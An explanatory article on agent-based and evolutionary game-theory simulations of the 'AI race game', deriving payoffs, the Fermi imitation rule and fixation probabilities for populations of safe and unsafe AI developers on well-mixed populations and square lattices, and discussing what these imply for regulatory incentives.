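# Agent-based simulation of AI safety incentives on well-mixed populations, lattices and networks

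## The AI race game and the simulated developers who play it

Researchers use agent-based simulations of AI safety incentives to study how competition affects the care that AI developers take. They simulate a population of developers, each of whom chooses between safe and unsafe development. Developers who earn little tend to copy those who earn more. The researchers can then add a fine, a reward or closer monitoring, run the simulation again and see whether safe development spreads. The practical question is whether such measures would make real developers safer.

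Observation cannot settle that question yet, because nobody has a record of many AI races run under different rules. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, say they built a model because of this lack of data. They also cite the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is highly developed and widely used, and that by then its course is hard to change. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, still found few attempts to quantify what proposed AI regulation would achieve. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a version of the race, but they still call the direct evidence limited.

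*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) gives two typical proposals for incentives, which are fines for companies whose AI causes damage and public money for research into beneficial AI. Guessing at incentives is risky because rules that are too weak leave the danger in place, while overly strict ones can stifle useful work. Strict rules also weigh most on small companies, so they may leave the market to a few large ones.

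An agent-based simulation tracks individual agents, each with a few attributes and rules of behaviour, and the programmer writes no equation for the population as a whole. The large-scale pattern emerges from many individual decisions, according to the definition in *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, an overview of research methods. Equations are quicker where they work, but Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, point out that the standard ones assume an infinite population, perfect mixing, and no chance in anyone's decisions. They show how this can go wrong with rock, paper, scissors. If a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it, the equations predict that the population will cycle forever from nearly all scissors to nearly all rock to nearly all paper. In a simulated population of 1,024 agents, the cycling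 stopped because two of the strategies died out, and which one survives depends on chance. There are far fewer than 1,024 AI developers, so chance ought to matter for them too.

Evolutionary game theory supplies the rule by which the population changes. Classical game theory studies what a rational player would choose, given what the others might do. John Maynard Smith and George Price extended it to animal contests in 1973 (Han 2023, *Evolutionary game theory*). Animals don't need to reason for a strategy to spread, because a strategy with a higher payoff leaves more descendants. That payoff depends on what everyone else is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* entry illustrates this with R. A. Fisher's argument about sex ratios. When females outnumber males, a male can expect more grandchildren than a female, and when males outnumber females the reverse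 is true, so the population settles at equal numbers. In models of companies, imitation replaces birth and death, and a developer that notices a competitor doing better adopts its approach. The assumption that real developers behave this way needs its own evidence.

The last part of the model is the interaction structure, which determines who competes with whom. Some companies compete in many markets and others in only one or two, so a developer does not face every other developer. Researchers represent this as a network, with agents as points and a link between any two that compete. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses the same links for imitation, so an agent in its simulations can copy only the agents it races against.

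### The rules of the race

Han and colleagues devised the AI race game, and Cimpeanu and colleagues put it on networks. Two developers compete for supremacy in some field of AI, which takes *W* development steps to reach. In every round, each developer plays either SAFE, following safety precautions, or UNSAFE, ignoring them. Precautions take money and time, so a SAFE round costs the developer *c* and moves it forward only one step. An UNSAFE round costs nothing extra and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. If *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.5, a developer that always plays UNSAFE finishes in about 67 rounds, while one that always plays SAFE needs 100.

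In each round, the market for intermediate AI products yields a benefit *b*, which the two developers split in proportion to their speed. The first developer to complete the *W* steps wins the prize *B*. If both finish together, each gets half.

Unsafe development carries two dangers. In each round, there is a probability *p_fo* that someone finds out the developer is ignoring safety. Customers then refuse its product, so it earns nothing in that round, but it keeps its speed and stays in the race. The larger danger is a disaster, in which the developer loses everything it has gained, including the prize. The probability of disaster over the whole race is *p_r* for a developer that is always unsafe, and half that for one that takes precautions half of the time.

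In this basic version, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. The payoffs leave out harm to people outside the race, which may seem odd given public worry about AI accidents. Han, Leibo and colleagues defend the emphasis on private risk by comparing AI with other catastrophes. In models of climate change, everyone shares the danger and hesitates to pay for prevention, whereas the winner in AI development takes most of the gains, and many of the worst failures may hit the developer and its immediate users first. Han and colleagues also worked out a version in which the competitors share the damage.

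A full strategy specifies what a developer plays in every round. The two that matter most here are "always safe" (AS), which plays SAFE every round, and "always unsafe" (AU), which never does. Han and colleagues also included a conditional strategy, which plays SAFE first and then repeats the opponent's last move. Cimpeanu and colleagues left it out to isolate the effect of the network.

### What each developer earns

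The payoffs for a single round come first. Each cell shows what the developer in the row earns against the opponent in the column.

| | Opponent plays SAFE | Opponent plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **SAFE** | $-c+\frac{b}{2}$ | $-c+(1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{s+1}+p_{fo}\,b$ |
| **UNSAFE** | $(1-p_{fo})\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $(1-p_{fo}^2)\frac{b}{2}$ |

Two safe developers each pay *c* and take half of the market. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, only the safe one pays *c*. In rounds when the unsafe developer escapes detection, the two split the market in proportion to their speeds, 1 to *s*. The safe developer gets the smaller share, *b*/(*s*+1), and the unsafe one gets *sb*/(*s*+1). If the unsafe developer is caught, the safe one takes the whole market.

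The cell for two unsafe developers takes one more step. A developer earns something only if it escapes detection, which happens with probability 1 − *p_fo*. Given that, its opponent escapes too with probability 1 − *p_fo*, and they split the market, or else the opponent gets caught and the first developer takes all of *b*. Together:

$$(1-p_{fo})\left[(1-p_{fo})\frac{b}{2}+p_{fo}\,b\right]=(1-p_{fo}^2)\frac{b}{2}$$

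Cimpeanu and colleagues print (1 − *p_fo*)*b*/2 in their matrix, without the square, although their text derives the formula above. Han and colleagues include the square in theirs.

Adding the prize and the disaster to the round payoffs gives the average payoff per round over the whole race. Here $\pi_{SU}$ is the round payoff of SAFE against UNSAFE, and the other three round payoffs are labelled the same way.

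| | Opponent is AS | Opponent is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | $\frac{B}{2W}+\pi_{SS}$ | $\pi_{SU}$ |
| **AU** | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W}+\pi_{US}\right)$ | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W}+\pi_{UU}\right)$ |

Two AS developers finish together after *W* rounds and share the prize, so each gets *B*/2*W* per round. An AS developer never beats an AU developer to the finish, so it earns only its round income from that match. The AU developer wins the whole prize *B* in *W*/*s* rounds, which is worth *sB*/*W* per round. Two AU developers finish equally fast and share the prize, so each gets *sB*/2*W* per round. The factor 1 − *p_r* in the bottom row is the probability that no disaster wipes out the gains.

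Numbers make the conflict easier to see. Take *c* = 1, *b* = 4, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000, *W* = 100, *p_fo* = 0.5 and *p_r* = 0.5, a combination that Cimpeanu and colleagues use for one of their main cases. The units are arbitrary. The round payoffs are then 1 for SAFE against SAFE, 1.8 for SAFE against UNSAFE, 1.2 for UNSAFE against SAFE and 1.5 for UNSAFE against UNSAFE. These are small and close together. The prize is worth 100 per step, so it swamps them:

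| | Opponent is AS | Opponent is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 50 + 1 = **51** | **1.8** |
| **AU** | 0.5 × (150 + 1.2) = **75.6** | 0.5 × (75 + 1.5) = **38.25** |

(With the misprinted formula the last figure would be 38, so in a race like this one the slip hardly matters.)

Against a safe opponent, a developer earns 51 by being safe and 75.6 by being unsafe. Against an unsafe opponent, it earns 1.8 by being safe and 38.25 by being unsafe. Unsafe development therefore earns more in both cases, despite a 50% chance of losing everything. But if both developers are unsafe, they earn 38.25 each, when they could have earned 51 each by being safe. Game theorists call a game with this ordering of payoffs a prisoner's dilemma. Some other values of *s* and *p_r* change the ordering and remove the conflict between individual and joint interests.

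The same table shows roughly how strong an incentive would have to be. If every unsafe developer paid a fine in every round, the fine would need to exceed 24.6 to make safety the better choice against a safe opponent, and 36.45 against an unsafe one. That is six to nine times the value of the entire market, which is worth only 4 per round. Even if every unsafe developer were caught in every round (*p_fo* = 1), the payoff of AU against AS would drop only from 75.6 to 75, because a developer that is caught loses its sales for the round but not the prize. Monitoring has this little effect only in short races. If the same prize were a million steps away, it would add only 0.01 per step, and the better choice would depend on the round payoffs, which monitoring does change.

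These figures are averages per round, and an unsafe developer's race has fewer rounds. Over a whole race, an AU developer that meets an AS developer can expect 0.5 × (10,000 + 80) = 5,040, while an AS developer that meets another AS developer gets 5,000 + 100 = 5,100. By this measure, unsafe development earns slightly less than safe development against a safe opponent, though it still earns more against an unsafe one (2,550, compared with 120). The per-round average gives a value to the time saved, which makes sense if a company goes straight on to the next race, but less sense if the prize can be won only once. Han and colleagues use the per-round average, and so does the work that builds on theirs.

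Later papers have simplified the game. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) adds sanctions and rewards, but it drops *p_fo* from the round payoffs and treats *W* as the average length of a race rather than a fixed number of steps.

### One step of a simulation

The matrix gives the payoffs for two developers who meet. Whether a whole population ends up safe also depends on who copies whom, so the program simulates this copying. Cimpeanu and colleagues used the procedure below.

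The program first assigns each agent AS or AU at random. Each agent then plays the race against each of its neighbours (the agents it is linked to), and the program adds up its payoffs. An AS agent with three AS neighbours and one AU neighbour gets a total of 3 × 51 + 1.8 = 154.8. If that AU neighbour has four AS neighbours, its total is 4 × 75.6 = 302.4.

Next the program draws one agent at random, A, and then one of A's neighbours, B, as a possible model. If both already use the same strategy, nothing can change. If they differ, A switches to B's strategy with probability

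$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(f_A-f_B)}}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two agents' total payoffs. This is the Fermi rule. The number β is the selection intensity, and it sets how strongly a difference in payoff affects the decision to copy. When β is 0 the payoffs drop out and A tosses a coin.

Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1. If A and B earn the same, A copies B with probability one half. The probability is 0.73 if B is ahead by 1, above 0.99 if B is ahead by 5, and 0.27 if B is behind by 1. In the example above, B leads by 147.6, so the AS agent is practically certain to turn unsafe. With payoffs this large, most of the randomness in a run comes from which agents the program draws and much less from the copying, though a smaller β would increase the share from copying.

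The name comes from statistical mechanics, from which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) borrowed the function in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*. In the physical version, a temperature takes the place of β. A hot system is nearly random, while a cold one nearly always moves to lower energy. They wanted a rule under which an agent occasionally copies another that is doing worse. In a very large population such mistakes cancel out, but in a small one they can decide which strategy takes over. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) describes the rule as commonly employed, and *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) uses it in a separate evolutionary model of AI safety. An alternative is to have each agent copy the most successful agent in its neighbourhood whenever that would be an improvement, which makes the copying decision deterministic.

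Whether or not A switches, everyone then plays again and the program draws a new A and a new B. At most one agent changes its strategy per step. A generation has as many steps as there are agents, so each agent gets on average one chance per generation to switch. Cimpeanu and colleagues checked that the results are similar when all agents update at once.

A single run could mislead, since the random starting strategies and random draws might favour one side, so Cimpeanu and colleagues ran every combination of parameters 25 times and averaged the results. For the irregular networks, they built ten examples of each type and did 25 runs on each, so each data point averages 250 runs. They varied the disaster probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, for example, and the unsafe speed from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25.

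The simulations measure the share of agents playing AU once the population has settled. They have no mutation, meaning that agents never try a strategy at random and only copy others. Copying can only spread strategies that are already present, so a population that has become entirely AS or entirely AU stays that way. An average AU share of 0.7 may therefore mean that seven runs in ten ended with everyone unsafe and the other three with everyone safe, rather than that 70% of developers cut corners in a single population.

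A high AU share is also not always bad by the model's own standard, the developers' average payoff. If the disaster probability in the worked example falls from 0.5 to 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 0.9 × 76.5 = 68.85 each, compared with 51 each for two safe ones. Han and colleagues call unsafe development "innovation" in such cases and say regulators should leave it alone. Readers who care about harm to third parties may disagree, since the payoffs leave that harm out.

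Cimpeanu and colleagues ran this procedure on three kinds of interaction structure. In a well-mixed population, every agent plays against every other and can copy any of them. In a square lattice, agents are arranged on a grid and each interacts only with the four next to it. The edges of the grid wrap around so that no agent sits at a border. In a scale-free network, most agents have few links and a few hubs have very many.

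| Structure | Agents | Links per agent | Generations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 100 | 99 | 1,000 |
| Square lattice | 1,024 (32 × 32) | 4 | 1,000 |
| Scale-free network | 1,000 | 4 on average | 10,000 |

The scale-free networks average four links per agent, a number chosen to match the lattice. A typical agent therefore has about the same number of competitors in both, and the main difference between the two is how unequally the links are spread.

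## Well-mixed populations, where every developer meets every other

Since every developer in a well-mixed population races against all the others, all safe developers earn the same amount, and so do all unsafe ones. The number of safe developers, *k*, therefore describes the whole population. This makes the case simple enough to solve with formulas, as Han and colleagues did. Later simulations on grids and networks use their results as a baseline.

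Let $\Pi_{SS}$, $\Pi_{SU}$, $\Pi_{US}$ and $\Pi_{UU}$ stand for the four payoffs per round over a whole race, so that $\Pi_{SU}$ is what an AS developer earns against an AU developer. In a population of *Z* developers, the average safe developer and the average unsafe developer earn

$$P_S(k)=\frac{(k-1)\,\Pi_{SS}+(Z-k)\,\Pi_{SU}}{Z-1},\qquad P_U(k)=\frac{k\,\Pi_{US}+(Z-k-1)\,\Pi_{UU}}{Z-1}$$

The "minus ones" are there because no developer races against itself. In the earlier worked example, with a disaster probability of 0.5 and a population of 50 safe and 50 unsafe developers, each safe developer gets 26.2 and each unsafe developer gets 57.1.

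### Three ways to find the outcome

The quickest method assumes an infinite population, in which luck averages out. If *x* is the share of safe developers, and $f_S$ and $f_U$ are the average payoffs of the two strategies, the replicator equation is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)\,\big[f_S(x)-f_U(x)\big]$$

Safety spreads whenever safe developers earn more than unsafe ones. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) makes change slow when either type is rare, because there are then few developers to copy or few left to convert. The Fermi rule leads to a different equation, as *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010) points out. That equation has $\tanh\big(\tfrac{\beta}{2}(f_S-f_U)\big)$ in place of the payoff difference. The two always have the same sign, so with two strategies the population moves in the same direction at a different speed and stops at the same places.

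The second method keeps the population finite and treats it as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. In one step, *k* can go up by one, go down by one or stay where it is. The probabilities of going up (+) and down (−) are

$$T^{\pm}(k)=\frac{k}{Z}\cdot\frac{Z-k}{Z}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\mp\beta[P_S(k)-P_U(k)]}}$$

The first two factors give the probability of drawing one developer of each type in the right order, and the third is the Fermi rule. Without mutation the population must end up entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The useful quantity is then the fixation probability, which is the probability that a single newcomer's strategy takes over everyone else. For one safe developer among *Z* − 1 unsafe ones it is

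$$\rho_S=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{i=1}^{Z-1}e^{-\beta D_i}},\qquad D_i=\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[P_S(j)-P_U(j)\big]$$

Here $D_i$ adds up the safe developers' lead in payoff as their number grows from 1 to *i*. When β is 0, every exponential is 1 and the newcomer succeeds by luck alone, with probability 1/*Z*. *Discrete Event Population Updates* (2026) uses this value as the baseline, so selection favours a strategy if its fixation probability is higher. In the worked example with 100 developers and β = 0.1, the baseline is 0.01, and a single unsafe developer takes over a safe population with probability 0.92. A single safe developer's chance of taking over an unsafe population is about $10^{133}$ times smaller than that.

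Han and colleagues also let developers occasionally try a strategy at random, so the population never gets permanently stuck. They assume this happens so rarely that each newcomer either takes over or disappears before the next one arrives. The population is therefore nearly always uniform, and it spends a fraction $\rho_S/(\rho_S+\rho_U)$ of its time entirely safe, where $\rho_U$ is the fixation probability of an unsafe newcomer. This assumption, called the small-mutation limit, greatly reduces the computation when there are more strategies. With 100 developers and three strategies, there are 5,151 possible populations but only three uniform ones. With ten strategies, there are more than four trillion possible populations, and *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) calls the full calculation infeasible for many games because of numbers this large.

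Random choices are rare enough for the limit to apply when their probability per update is below 1/(*Z* ln *Z*), according to *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020). For 100 developers, this threshold is about 0.002, or one random choice in 460 updates. Han and colleagues adopt the limit for numerical convenience. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives a more substantive reason for making the same assumption in cybersecurity, which is that fundamentally new AI-assisted attacks and defences appear much less often than routine ones. It is an open question whether AI companies rethink their safety policies that rarely.

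The third method is direct simulation, using the procedure described in the previous section. For two strategies in a well-mixed population, it serves mainly as a check. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, compared three families of methods on two-strategy games because researchers had been using simulation and numerical approximation without comparing their accuracy. Simulation becomes necessary when *k* no longer describes the population. On a 32 × 32 grid, for example, the positions of the safe developers matter, and there are $2^{1024}$ possible arrangements. Simulation is also the usual choice when mutation is frequent and there are many strategies.

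### When the prize dominates

Han and colleagues studied 100 developers with β = 0.1, *c* = 1, *b* = 4 and *B* = 10,000. Their early regime has *W* = 100, which makes the prize worth 100 per step. The round payoffs are so small by comparison that they can be dropped, and the game then depends on a single number:

$$q=s(1-p_r)$$

This is the speed of an unsafe developer, discounted by the probability that a disaster wipes out its gains. In units of *B*/*W*, the payoffs are:

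| | Opponent is AS | Opponent is AU |
|---|---|---|
| **AS** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **AU** | *q* | *q*/2 |

In the worked example, *q* is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The simplified payoffs are 50, 0, 75 and 37.5, compared with exact values of 51, 1.8, 75.6 and 38.25.

Developers are collectively better off if everyone is safe when 1/2 exceeds *q*/2, which means *q* < 1, or

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}$$

Whether safety spreads depends on the two fixation probabilities. When one divides the first by the second, the sums cancel and leave

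$$\frac{\rho_S}{\rho_U}=\exp\left\{\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[(Z-2)(\Pi_{SS}-\Pi_{UU})+Z(\Pi_{SU}-\Pi_{US})\Big]\right\}$$

In a large population, the difference between *Z* − 2 and *Z* hardly matters. Safe newcomers then succeed more often than unsafe ones if

$$\Pi_{SS}+\Pi_{SU}>\Pi_{US}+\Pi_{UU}$$

A strategy that satisfies this condition is risk-dominant: it earns more against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Here the condition is 1/2 + 0 > *q* + *q*/2, so *q* must be below 1/3, or

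$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

The dilemma zone lies between the two boundaries. In it, safe development would give developers a higher payoff, but unsafe development spreads anyway. For *s* = 1.5, the zone runs from 0.33 to 0.78. Han and colleagues call the region above it the compliance zone and the region below it the innovation zone.

In the dilemma zone, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when *q* is between 1/2 and 1, as in the worked example, and a stag hunt when *q* is below 1/2. The stag hunt is named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag gets the most if the other does too, and nothing otherwise. Being safe corresponds to hunting the stag, so a developer's best reply is to match its opponent's choice, whether safe or unsafe.

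| *q* | *p_r* when *s* = 1.5 | Game | Pays developers better | Risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Below 0.33 | No conflict | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 1/2 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Prisoner's dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 0.67 to 0.78 | Stag hunt | Safe | Unsafe |
| Below 1/3 | Above 0.78 | Stag hunt | Safe | Safe |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer who expects everyone else to be safe still has a reason to cut corners, so policy has to change the payoffs. In a stag hunt, convincing developers that the others will be safe may be enough.

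A faster unsafe strategy moves both boundaries up. With *s* = 5, the dilemma zone is much narrower, running from 0.80 to 0.93, because the innovation zone takes up most of the range. A regulator who follows the advice of Han and colleagues to leave the innovation zone alone needs a good estimate of *p_r*, because at *s* = 1.5 they would leave developers alone at a disaster probability of 0.3 but intervene at 0.4.

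The lower boundary depends on counting payoffs per round, which brings *s* into *q*. If developers instead compare their earnings over a whole race, an unsafe winner gets *B* regardless of its speed, and *q* becomes 1 − *p_r*. Safety is then collectively better at any disaster probability above zero, and risk-dominant above 0.67, whatever the value of *s*. This removes the innovation zone and, with it, the case for leaving unsafe developers alone.

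The upper boundary is sharp at the settings Han and colleagues chose. A population of only AS and AU, with the small round payoffs put back in, spends less than 0.001% of its time safe at *p_r* = 0.76, 23% at 0.77 and more than 99.99% at 0.78. The change is more gradual when β is smaller. At β = 0.001, the lowest value they tried, the share of time spent safe rises from 13% at *p_r* = 0.6 to 81% at 0.9.

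### Why the starting point matters

Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated the same well-mixed population and found the same zones, although their developers never try a strategy at random. The results agree because each developer is equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start of a run.

In the stag hunt, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only if there are enough of them. Setting the two average payoffs equal gives the tipping point:

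$$x^*=\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Safety spreads to everyone above this share and dies out below it. When *q* is 1/3, the tipping point is exactly one half. A developer in a half-safe population is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe opponent, which is the situation that defines risk dominance. The risk-dominant strategy therefore earns more from the first step, and its lead grows as it spreads. Strong selection keeps chance from reversing this. A prisoner's dilemma has no tipping point, and unsafe development takes over from any mixed start.

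Selection in these simulations is very strong. Cimpeanu and colleagues set β to 1 and add up each developer's payoffs over 99 opponents, so the same difference in payoff per race counts 990 times as much as it does for Han and colleagues, who set β to 0.1 and take the average. The remaining randomness comes largely from the initial number of safe developers, which is typically between 40 and 60 out of 100. For *s* = 1.5, a run can therefore end up either safe or unsafe when *p_r* is between about 0.75 and 0.81.

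A different starting mix of developers can reverse the result. At *p_r* = 0.9, deep in the compliance zone, the tipping point is 14% safe developers with the exact payoffs. If only 10 of the 100 developers were safe at first, strong selection would make everyone unsafe, although the small-mutation calculation predicts a safe population practically all the time.

Both answers are correct, but they describe different time spans. At β = 0.1 and *p_r* = 0.9, a single safe newcomer takes over an unsafe population with a probability of only 0.0009, a tenth of the probability under neutral drift. Safety is still risk-dominant because a single unsafe newcomer is far less likely to take over a safe population. If one in 460 updates is a random choice, an unsafe population would take roughly 10,000 generations to become safe, so an industry that starts out unsafe could remain so for a long time even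 in the compliance zone.

### When the prize is far away

In the late regime, Han and colleagues set *W* to a million steps, so the round payoffs and the probability of getting caught determine the outcome.

The boundaries follow from the same two comparisons. Everyone being safe pays developers better when $\pi_{SS}>(1-p_r)\,\pi_{UU}$, which gives

$$p_r>1-\frac{b-2c}{b(1-p_{fo}^2)}$$

AS is risk-dominant when $\pi_{SS}+\pi_{SU}>(1-p_r)(\pi_{US}+\pi_{UU})$, or

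$$p_r>1-\frac{\pi_{SS}+\pi_{SU}}{\pi_{US}+\pi_{UU}}$$

If nobody ever gets caught, the right-hand side of the second condition becomes

$$\frac{4c(s+1)+2b(s-1)}{b(1+3s)}$$

Cimpeanu and colleagues print both late boundaries with "less than" signs in both the preprint and the published version. This must be a mistake, since a higher risk of disaster can only make safety more attractive. Their examples confirm it. At *p_fo* = 0.6, the first boundary is 0.22, and they treat safety as better when *p_r* = 0.3 but not when *p_r* = 0.1. Their formula for the second boundary holds only when *p_fo* = 0.

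With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, the boundaries are:

| *p_fo* | Safety pays developers better when *p_r* is above | AS is risk-dominant when *p_r* is above | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | Too little safety |
| 0.175 | 0.48 | 0.48 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.34 | Too much safety |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0 | Too much safety |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | None |

The case *p_fo* = 0.6 and *p_r* = 0.1 shows how there can be too much safety. A safe developer earns 1 against a safe opponent and 2.04 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe developer earns 0.86 and 1.15 against the same opponents. Safety is the better choice against either opponent, yet two unsafe developers earn 1.15 each and two safe ones only 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which safety is the defecting strategy. A safe developer takes the whole market whenever its unsafe competitor gets caught, so precautions can win it customers.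 That advantage disappears when everyone takes precautions, but each developer still bears the cost *c*.

Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in this zone, for example by monitoring less. This advice is again based only on the developers' payoffs, although customers in the model presumably value safety too, since they refuse products they know to be unsafe.

Late races can also produce a lasting mixture, because each strategy may do better when it is rare. At *p_fo* = 0.3 and *p_r* = 0.35, the replicator equation leads to a stable population that is 58% safe. The small-mutation calculation at β = 0.1 gives a similar figure, 55%, but it means that everyone is safe 55% of the time and everyone is unsafe the rest of the time. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that in games of this type the time until one strategy takes over grows exponentially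 with population size, so in a large population it practically never happens. A simulation with selection as strong as Cimpeanu and colleagues use would stay near the mixture for any run of realistic length.

### Retaliation, more competitors and shared disasters

In most of their calculations, Han and colleagues included a third, conditional strategy that starts out safe and then copies its opponent's last move. Such retaliation protects cooperation in many repeated games but achieves nothing in an early race, and *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* reports the same. The unsafe developer gains a lead of *s* − 1 steps in the first round, which is half a step when *s* is 1.5. Both then move at the same speed, so the unsafe developer keeps its lead to the finish and wins the whole prize.

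In late races the conditional strategy does much better, because there is hardly any prize to lose. It becomes risk-dominant against AU at exactly half the disaster probability at which safety starts to give developers a higher payoff. Without monitoring, these probabilities are 0.25 and 0.50. Adding the strategy therefore turns a shortage of safety at low monitoring into an excess.

This result depends on a questionable entry in the payoff matrix. Against an AU opponent, the conditional developer is unsafe from the second round on, but the matrix gives it no risk of disaster. Han and colleagues say that this risk grows with the share of rounds in which a developer ignores safety. Under that rule, the conditional strategy would face almost the full *p_r*, and its boundary would rise to 0.50. It would then be risk-dominant only where safety also gives developers a higher payoff. Leaving out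 the risk would make sense if only the winner of a race could cause a disaster.

More competitors make early races more dangerous. When *N* teams race at once, a safe team gets a share of the prize only if all the others are safe too, while an unsafe team always gets one. The lower boundary stays at 1 − 1/*s*, but the upper one becomes

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{N H_N s},\qquad H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$$

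For *s* = 1.5, the risk level above which teams comply without outside support rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten. The compliance zone almost disappears, so in a race with many teams, safety needs outside support at nearly every risk level above 0.33.

In late races, extra teams also widen the range in which unsafe development earns more, but this is partly because the model fixes the market's total value at *b* however many teams share it, while each safe team bears the full cost *c*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, four safe teams would each earn nothing from their products. Han and colleagues raised *b* to 6 for their examples with five teams.

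In a harsher variant, an unsafe developer that gets caught loses its sales for that round and many later ones. This didn't change the results of early races, because the developer can still win the prize. The results of late races were the same as if every unsafe developer were caught in every round.

In the last variation, a safe developer also loses a fraction γ of its income when its unsafe opponent causes a disaster. In early races neither boundary moves, because a safe developer that loses the race has almost no income to lose. In late races, the shared damage makes safety less rewarding. With full sharing and no monitoring, AS is risk-dominant only when the disaster probability is above 0.74, up from 0.64. Han and colleagues still find that the dilemma in late races shrinks, because the main problem in their three-strategy population was too much safety.

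Their version leaves the payoff of two unsafe developers unchanged, as if they shared a single risk of disaster. If each developer could cause a separate disaster, and either disaster ruined both, they would keep their gains with probability $(1-p_r)^2$. The early dilemma zone for *s* = 1.5 would run from 0.18 to 0.71 instead of 0.33 to 0.78.

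## Square lattices, where developers meet only their neighbours

On a square lattice, a grid whose opposite edges are joined, each developer races against and copies only its four nearest neighbours or, in a common variant, all eight developers around it. Safe and unsafe development can therefore settle in different parts of the grid, and a safe developer with safe neighbours may do well even when most developers are unsafe.

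Researchers use the square lattice, although no real industry is arranged this way, because it makes competition and imitation local while giving every developer the same number of neighbours. If safety spreads further on the lattice than in a well-mixed population, well-connected developers cannot be the reason.

### How clusters protect cooperators

Most research on grids concerns cooperation in general. A cooperator plays the strategy that gives the highest payoff if everyone adopts it, and a defector plays the other strategy. In the dilemma zone of an early race, AS developers are the cooperators and AU developers are the defectors.

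In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put a prisoner's dilemma on a grid and found that cooperators could survive there. In their game, a cooperator earns 1 from another cooperator, a defector earns *T* (between 1 and 2) from a cooperator, and nobody earns anything from a defector (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2008, *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*). In a well-mixed population, a defector always earns about *T* times as much as a cooperator, so defection takes over.

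On an eight-neighbour grid, the result depends on how the agents are arranged. Suppose *T* is 1.5 and a block of cooperators meets a block of defectors along a straight border. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while the defector opposite has only three and earns 4.5. If that defector copies its most successful neighbour, it becomes a cooperator and the cooperating block grows.

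Nowak and May used a copying rule in which the highest scorer in each neighbourhood takes over the middle cell after each round. All cells update at once. The rule involves no chance, so the starting pattern determines everything that follows. Some patterns freeze, while others keep changing chaotically, with cooperators and defectors both persisting. The grid does not always protect cooperators. In EvoLudo, an online tutorial on evolutionary games, they die out once the cost of cooperating is too large relative to its benefit.

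### Does everyone have to move at once?

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected to Nowak and May's simultaneous updating because animals and people do not all change strategy at the same moment. They reran the simulation on a 99 × 99 grid of cooperators with one defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating, it produced the same intricate, symmetrical pattern that Nowak and May had published. When at most one agent changed at a time, every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations.

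Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994 that the benefit of spatial structure was robust in a variety of settings. Roca and colleagues later tested the question more widely, simulating 10,000 agents on grids with several copying rules in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and two other families of games. Timing made little difference when agents copied a random neighbour with a probability that depended on payoffs. When agents always copied the best neighbour, timing mattered mainly in a small group of games with *T* above about 1.67, which includes the one Huberman and Glance had picked, so their objection was right about that game but does not generalise far.

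It is more natural to assume that AI developers change one at a time, since they do not all revise their safety policies on the same date. However, they may learn about each other's results late. Huberman and Glance found that cooperation recovered when agents acted on out-of-date scores, and increased with longer delays.

### A game in which the grid does harm

In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli showed that a grid can also reduce cooperation. They used the snowdrift game, named after two drivers whose road is blocked by snow. Each would prefer the other to shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. The best reply is therefore the opposite of what the other driver does, and a well-mixed population settles at a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. On the grid, cooperation was slightly above the well-mixed level when the temptation to defect was low, and below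 it when the temptation was moderate or high.

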